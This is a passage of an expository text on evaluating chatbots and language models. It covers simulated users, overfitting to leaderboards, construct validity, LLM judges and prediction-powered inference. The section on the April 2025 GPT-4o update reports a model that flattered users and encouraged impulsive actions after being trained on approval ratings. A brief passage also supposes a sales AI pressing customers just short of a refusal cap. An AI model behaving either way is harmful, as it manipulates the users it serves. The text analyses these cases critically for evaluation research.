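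Direct evidence about newer models is scarce. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compares successive versions of ChatGPT, but without users. A doctor who worked on the Oxford experiment wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but did not name the studies. A Chinese trial registered as *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* would provide more direct evidence, but its registration gives no results. The trial randomly assigns people to DeepSeek or a search engine, gives them one of 48 health scenarios, and compares their answers with their first guesses and with the model's own answers.

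### Simulated users

Recruiting more than a thousand people for every new chatbot is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. The simulated users did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of 300 conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3 per cent.

The simulated users' results were also far less varied than those of real people. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each combination of model and scenario, and in 26 of 30 combinations the simulated users chose the right action in all ten conversations or in none. Real people given the same scenario differ in what they notice, how they describe it and whom they believe.

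Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated results predicted real ones by fitting a line, for each chatbot, through the scores for the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point rise among simulated users went with a 10-point rise among real ones. For choosing the right action, the slopes were 0.20 to 0.33. A slope can be this low even if the simulation correctly identifies which scenarios are harder. For example, if real users scored 30 per cent wherever simulated users scored 0, and 60 per cent wherever simulated users scored 100, the slope would be 0.30. For naming conditions, however, the slopes were −0.17 to −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict where real people would struggle.

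*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer service chatbots in which a language model plays a customer who wants to return or change an order. The chatbot succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in the correct state and gives the customer all the required information. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, the success rate was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulated customer between two tests could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the chatbot.

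The researchers then had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks that failed in all five simulated runs to tasks that succeeded in all five. This selection made simulated success average 50 per cent. With American participants, success averaged 45.2 per cent. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The hardest tasks never succeeded with a simulated customer but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with real ones, while tasks with 60 per cent success in simulation succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time.

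Seshadri and colleagues summarised these gaps as

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |human successᵢ − simulated successᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at difficulty level i. The result for American participants was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this error probably comes from the way the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0 per cent" tasks would have succeeded if the researchers had simply run the simulation again. Fresh simulated runs of the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the gap was due to real people.

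This problem cannot explain the differences between groups, because all participants drew from the same set of tasks. Among Americans, the chatbot succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. Among those aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although there were only 22 Black speakers in this age group. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated customers could miss a failure that affects one group of real customers much more than another.

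Simulated users are useful for finding faults. If a chatbot deletes the wrong order for a simulated customer, the developer has found an error and can fix it without knowing how often it will happen to real people. But the developer needs to compare simulated users with real customers to estimate how often customers will succeed or which group will have more trouble.

### When developers optimise for a score

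A measure can predict an outcome well until people start trying to raise the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose chatbots' scores depend on quality and on a style that voters like, and the two are uncorrelated. Before anybody trains for the score, quality accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in scores and style for 40 per cent, so the score correlates with quality at √0.60, or 0.77. If developers find style easier to change than quality, the chatbots may come to differ mostly in style. Once quality accounts for only 20 per cent of the variance, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the scoring method has not changed.

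Collecting more votes would not restore the correlation between scores and outcomes, because voters consistently prefer certain styles. Flattery can raise scores just as length or formatting can, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena conversations making up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples. A GPT-4o judge then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

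The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. Some of the gain may come from familiar questions, since 7.3 per cent of questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The experiment shows that the gain was specific, but training on real conversations may also have made the model better at answering real questions, which a multiple-choice test would not detect.

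LMArena objected that the experiment provides no evidence about Arena scores, because ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had relied on a reported correlation of 98.6 per cent between rankings on the two. That correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, because it was measured on models trained in other ways, and any measure can lose validity when models are optimised for it.

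The matchmaking platform's developers tried to improve the AI consultant by rewriting its instructions, and its average pacing score rose from 1.60 in the pilot to 2.70. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that sales would rise, because pacing scores may partly reflect how willing customers already were to buy. The new scoring rules cap the pacing score when the consultant continues after three refusals. An AI tuned to these rules could learn to stop after the third refusal but press customers just as hard before it.

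Chen and colleagues recommend a randomised trial with purchases as the outcome. The platform could assign some customers to the old version of the AI and others to the new one, then compare how many in each group buy a subscription. It would also need to count refunds over the following weeks, since a version that presses customers harder might look better if only purchases were counted.

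## Undefined constructs and the combination of several measures

A company learns more about its chatbot by counting both purchases and refunds than by counting either alone. But combining measures helps only if evaluators know what each one should capture, and two large reviews found that researchers often leave this unclear.

### What the reviews found

Braggaar and colleagues searched four databases in December 2021 and reviewed 122 papers on task-oriented chatbots, which help people with a particular job such as returning a purchase. The papers measured 109 constructs. Of these, 37 concerned the user's experience and 31 the chatbot's language, but only two concerned whether the chatbot understood the user. Few papers defined their constructs, and some that did defined the same term in incompatible ways.

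Satisfaction was the most common construct. One definition compares the chatbot's performance with what the user expected. Another requires that users get the information they want, feel comfortable with the system and do not wait too long. A customer who correctly expects a shop chatbot to be useless could count as satisfied under the first definition but not the second. Efficiency depends on the purpose of the conversation. Researchers often measure it by counting turns, and fewer turns are better for somebody who wants to return shoes, but a person who chats for fun may prefer more.

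Researchers also used the same measure for very different constructs. They used BLEU for more than five. BLEU is calculated the same way whether researchers call the result quality or fluency, so readers can't tell from the name what the score captures. The review probably understates how common this was, because Braggaar and colleagues left out papers that used only BLEU or F-scores.

Papers that had people rate correctness always used a single question. In one paper, that question was how "relevant/correct" the answer was. A customer who asks about returns and receives the right opening times has no good way to rate this, because the chatbot's answer is correct but irrelevant.

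For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in general, taken from leading conferences and covering subjects such as reasoning, alignment and code generation. Of the benchmarks, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they tested. The reviewers considered 47.8 per cent of these definitions contested, so about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. There was probably more reason to define the target in these papers than in the chatbot papers, since each one introduced a new test.

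Just over half of the benchmark papers (53.4 per cent) gave some evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even suggestions that a design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a gap between two systems is larger than chance would produce. If one chatbot answers 71 per cent of 500 questions correctly and another answers 74 per cent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, assuming that their errors are independent, so the 3-point lead is weak evidence that the second chatbot is better.

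The reviewers did not always agree with one another either. When two of Bean's experts coded the same 46 papers, their average kappa (in a version equivalent to the coefficient S) was 0.524. Two people deciding which of 64 papers to include in Braggaar's review had a kappa of 0.491. The percentages are therefore approximate. They are more dependable for things that are easy to check, such as whether a paper contains a statistical test, than for matters of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested.

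Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers state what a construct includes and excludes, and measure its components separately. Stating exclusions can help when a construct is contested. For example, a shop could specify that an apology alone does not count as empathy. They also recommend testing unrelated skills separately. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1 per cent) required answers in a particular format, such as structured data, so a model could lose marks for formatting even when its answer was otherwise correct.

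### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Scores may not measure a construct even if it is well defined. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can show whether scores with different names measure different things. An evaluator measures at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and puts the correlations between all the scores in one table.

The figures below are invented. Annotators and an LLM judge each scored the same chatbot conversations for empathy and correctness, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

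| | Empathy, annotators | Correctness, annotators | Empathy, judge | Correctness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, annotators | (0.75) | | | |
| Correctness, annotators | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Empathy, judge | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.92) | |
| Correctness, judge | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.80 | (0.94) |

The judge's empathy and correctness scores seem to reflect mostly a general impression of each conversation. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.80, and the judge's empathy scores correlate almost as strongly with the annotators' *correctness* scores (0.40) as with the annotators' empathy scores (0.45). An evaluator who reported only the 0.45 correlation could describe the judge as moderately valid.

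The annotators' scores for correctness and empathy correlate at only 0.30, so it is unlikely that the chatbot's correct replies really were the empathetic ones. Noise is not a good explanation either, because correcting for unreliability with the attenuation formula raises the agreement on empathy only from 0.45 to 0.54, still far below 0.80. The annotators could be wrong about empathy, and the evaluator would need another method to find out, such as asking customers whether they felt understood.

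Finch and colleagues tested the labels in ABC-Eval by how well they predicted an overall score. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix requires no such score, but the methods must differ. They meant agreement between measures of the same construct to come from independent procedures, and two LLM judges with similar training are hardly independent.

### The matrix applied to an LLM judge

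Xiao and colleagues included the matrix in MetricEval, their framework for testing the reliability and validity of automatic metrics. They tried it on 16 types of metric, using news summaries written by 17 models. One of these was G-Eval, which prompts a language model to reason about a text and then score it.

The table shows results for G-Eval with GPT-4 as the model. For each quality, the middle column gives the correlation between G-Eval's scores and experts' scores, and the last column gives the strongest correlation between G-Eval's scores for that quality and its scores for another.

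| Quality | With experts, same quality | With itself, different quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.90 (relevance) |
| Factual consistency | 0.72 | 0.71 (relevance) |
| Fluency | 0.60 | 0.71 (coherence) |
| Relevance | 0.76 | 0.90 (coherence) |

Factual consistency was the only quality for which G-Eval's scores correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings than with its own scores for another quality, and the difference was just 0.01. Its coherence scores also correlated more strongly with the experts' fluency ratings (0.75) than with their coherence ratings (0.65). With 17 models, a difference of 0.10 could easily be chance, but a correlation of 0.90 between G-Eval's scores for two supposedly distinct qualities is hard to dismiss.

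The experts are partly to blame. A factor analysis of their ratings supported four separate qualities, but the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86, so a judge can hardly learn to distinguish the two from these ratings. Xiao and colleagues suggest checking first whether the definitions differ, then the instructions to annotators, and then whether the test contains texts that are good on one quality and bad on the other.

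They also found the opposite profile in SummaQA, a metric that uses a summary to answer questions about the original article. It responded only to factual consistency. Its correlation with the experts on that quality was slightly lower than G-Eval's, but Xiao and colleagues considered it a more desirable measure of factual consistency. Their preference is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what went wrong, though somebody who only wants to predict the experts' ratings would still do better with G-Eval.

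### Correlations that come from model size

Correlations across models can also mislead because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. If two tests each correlate with model size at 0.70 and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70), which a researcher could mistake for evidence that they measure the same construct.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from the models' size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

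A standard factor analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained. Model size predicted 47 per cent of the variation in this factor. A researcher might have named it "general ability", although it partly reflected the number of parameters.

Kearns proposed a model that gives size a separate role. In this model, the dominant factor split into two of similar importance (41 and 36 per cent). However, a version that gave size no role and changed only the assumed curve between ability and scores produced nearly the same split (41 and 37 per cent). The new model predicted unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the difference was not significant. The evidence therefore supports the warning about size more strongly than it supports the new model.

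The 0.48 that remains after controlling for size could reflect a common ability or better training data, since either would help with many tasks at once. Many models on public leaderboards are also near-copies of one another. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut its sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, while Kearns excluded only models with incomplete results.

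In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a translated English benchmark could replace one written in the local language. They tested 29 models on seven pairs of benchmarks in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For each pair, they checked whether scores on the translated test helped predict scores on the local one after controlling for model size and proficiency in the language. They clearly did for four pairs and marginally for two.

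The exception was a test of facts about Sweden. The translated benchmark ranked the models in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.51, but did not significantly improve the prediction once size and proficiency were known. The test of Swedish facts was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may have contributed. With 29 models, the study could also have missed a small effect.

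These studies concern benchmarks, but researchers who validate a metric by ranking chatbots face the same difficulty. If the chatbots range from very small to very large, human ratings of empathy and correctness will probably both rise with size. A metric that measures only correctness would then correlate well with the empathy ratings. An evaluator can avoid this by also comparing conversations with a single chatbot, which keeps size constant.

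### Triangulation

*Triangulation* means using several methods, data sources or evaluators to study one question. Braggaar and colleagues sort the methods for evaluating chatbots into asking people, looking at the data and calculating automatic metrics.

Evaluators can ask users for their views before, during or after a conversation. Questions asked beforehand reveal what users expect, although very few of the reviewed studies asked any. Some researchers have users think aloud during the conversation, which can show where they became confused, but people cannot put every thought into words. Afterward, evaluators can use a questionnaire to collect scores they can compare and an interview to learn the reasons for users' views.

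Researchers can read the conversations to see what happened, including things that users forget or never notice, such as a customer rephrasing a request three times before giving up. But a log may contain very little about how the customer felt, as van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measure only what is measurable*. If a chatbot offers only buttons, a delighted customer and a furious one can leave identical logs. Van Miltenburg and colleagues propose that researchers work out how rich a conversation must be before anyone can infer a given construct from it, and use questionnaires when it is not rich enough.

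They also suggest designing chatbots that get users to say more. For example, a closing "have a good day!" may prompt a reply that hints at the customer's mood. But this also changes the conversation the evaluator wants to measure, and a polite "you too" may be just habit.

Automatic metrics take little effort to run and are repeatable, so a developer can use them on every version of a chatbot. They usually have precise definitions, which makes it easier to work out what they leave out. The number of turns, for example, is an exact count, but a low count can mean either that the chatbot solved the user's problem quickly or that the user soon gave up.

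A team can use these methods in sequence. The shop might first interview customers and helpdesk staff to decide what the chatbot should achieve, then use automatic metrics to catch faults during development. Once a version works, the shop can collect ratings from real users, and after the launch it can check whether fewer people contact the helpdesk about returns. This order saves money because the expensive methods come last. But if an early metric misses an important quality, the shop may discard the best version before any user has tried it.

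Applying several methods to the same conversations is more expensive but allows direct comparison. If the shop has a log, a rating and a record of the return for each conversation, it can look for conversations where the log looks fine but the customer never sent the shoes back. If each method is applied to a separate sample, the shop can compare only averages.

### When averaging helps

An evaluator may want to average several measures that capture the same construct. As with annotators and LLM judges, averaging removes only the errors that the measures do not share. Suppose half of the variance in each measure comes from quality. In one case, the other half is error that is independent between measures. In the other, 30 per cent comes from reply length, with longer replies scoring higher on every measure, and only 20 per cent is independent error. If length is unrelated to quality, the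 average correlates with quality as follows:

| Number of measures | Independent errors | Shared liking for long replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.79 |

For three measures, the calculation is √(0.50/(0.50 + 0.50/3)) with independent errors and √(0.50/(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20/3)) with the shared liking. An evaluator with only one measure could not tell the two cases apart, because both give 0.71.

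Adding a weaker measure with different faults can improve an evaluation more than adding another good measure with the same faults. Suppose the shop has one measure that favours long replies and adds a record of whether the customer had to get in touch again. This record correlates with quality at only 0.63, but reply length does not affect it. The average of the two correlates with quality at 0.79, as high as the average of an unlimited number of measures that all favour length.

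This is the statistical reason to combine a judge, a questionnaire and a record of whether users return, although three LLM judges would be easier to set up.

Averaging makes less sense when the measures capture different constructs. A chatbot that gains half a standard deviation in friendliness and loses half in correctness has an average change of zero. If the shop looked only at the combined score, it would miss that its friendlier chatbot now gives customers the wrong deadline for returns, whereas separate scores would show the loss in correctness.

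### When measures conflict

Suppose a new version of the shop's chatbot cuts the escalation rate from 30 to 20 per cent, while the average customer rating falls from 3.9 to 3.6. With 100 ratings for each version and a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference in ratings has a standard error of 0.17, so the drop could plausibly be due to chance. With 1,000 ratings each, the standard error is 0.05 and chance is a poor explanation.

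The two measures may also cover different people. Every conversation counts towards the escalation rate, but only some customers leave a rating, and the new version may have changed which ones do. The shop can check this by comparing response rates, or by inviting a random sample of customers to leave a rating.

If the conflict is real, both measures may still be accurate, since a chatbot that makes it harder to reach an employee would lower both figures. The quickest way to check for this is to read low-rated conversations that never reached the helpdesk.

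The escalation rate is enough for planning the helpdesk's staffing, but not for deciding whether to keep the new version. The shop should choose the deciding measure before seeing the results, because otherwise a team that wants to launch can nearly always find one score that went up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to make such a decision about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company's account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before launching a model, OpenAI ran it on sets of test questions, checked it for safety, had experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users. It compared these users' reactions with those of users on the old version, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

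The tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, though it had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

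The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

The favourable results were less independent of the training than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably strengthened the model's tendency to agree with people. OpenAI then used similar ratings to help decide whether the update was an improvement. If users reward agreement in both training and the trial, a model that has learned to agree too readily will do well in the trial because of that fault.

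The trial may also have been too short to reveal the harm, since a user may enjoy having a bad idea praised and regret it a month later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in a post on its forum entitled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A vague doubt from expert testers is a good reason to investigate an update, but it should not automatically override the quantitative results. OpenAI does not say how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody can estimate how good their warnings are. If testers find something slightly off in most updates, letting doubts block a launch would block most launches. To investigate, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, looked for a pattern, and checked how often the old and new versions agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

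OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates before launch. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. This gives testers' doubts a formal role, but someone still has to decide which doubts are serious enough to block a launch.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

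An evaluator often has thousands of scores from an LLM judge and only a few hundred human labels. Pooling them would let the judge's errors swamp the labels. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses the labels to estimate the judge's average error and then removes it:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

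Here f is the judge's score. The first sum covers N conversations that only the judge has scored. The second gives the average difference between the human label Y and the judge's score over n conversations that have both.

Suppose the shop wants to know what share of customers had their problem solved. The judge marks 78 per cent of 10,000 conversations as solved. People label another 200, chosen at random, and mark 70 per cent as solved, while the judge marks 80 per cent of the same 200 as solved. The judge's figure is therefore 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 10, or 68 per cent.

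The standard error is

√(var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n)

If the judge and the people disagree on 28 of the 200 conversations, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. With the human labels alone, the standard error would be 3.2 points, so using the judge's scores as well improves precision as much as about 115 extra labels would. With the judge's scores alone, it would be only 0.4 points, but the estimate would be about 10 points too high.

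Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the system that supplies the predictions, so the judge doesn't have to be accurate. A more accurate judge gives a narrower interval, but a poor one can give a wider interval than the human labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. If the judge in this example disagreed with people on 60 of the 200 conversations, with the same average bias, the standard error would rise to 3.8 points, higher than if the shop had ignored the judge.

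A weight λ solves this problem:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the N conversations − judge's average on the n labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the labels. For the poor judge it is about 0.25, which brings the standard error back down to 3.2 points.

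*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets out the conditions for the basic method. Both sets of conversations must be random draws from the same population. If people label only the conversations that customers complained about, they will learn about the judge's errors on complaints, which may be quite different from its errors elsewhere. The judge must also be independent of the data used for the estimate. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the judge matches the 200 labels will underestimate its errors on the other 10,000 conversations, and needs new labels for the correction.

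The correction also applies only to the average it was calculated for. Two chatbots may need separate labels, because a judge biased towards long replies will score the wordier one more generously. An estimate of 68 per cent also does not show the outcome for any individual customer.

Above all, the method treats the human labels as correct. If annotators mark a conversation as solved whenever the chatbot sounds helpful, the estimate will move towards the share of conversations that sound helpful, and the confidence interval will not reflect this error. Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels can also bias the estimate. Suppose 2 per cent of replies are dangerous and annotators mislabel 5 per cent of both dangerous and safe replies. They will then mark 6.8 per cent as dangerous (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05), and the method will reproduce that figure.

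The labels can be customers' reports of what happened rather than annotators' opinions. The shop could telephone 200 randomly chosen customers, ask whether they managed to return their shoes, and use the answers to correct the judge. It would have to try hard to reach all of them, because customers who gave up on the chatbot may also be less willing to answer the phone.
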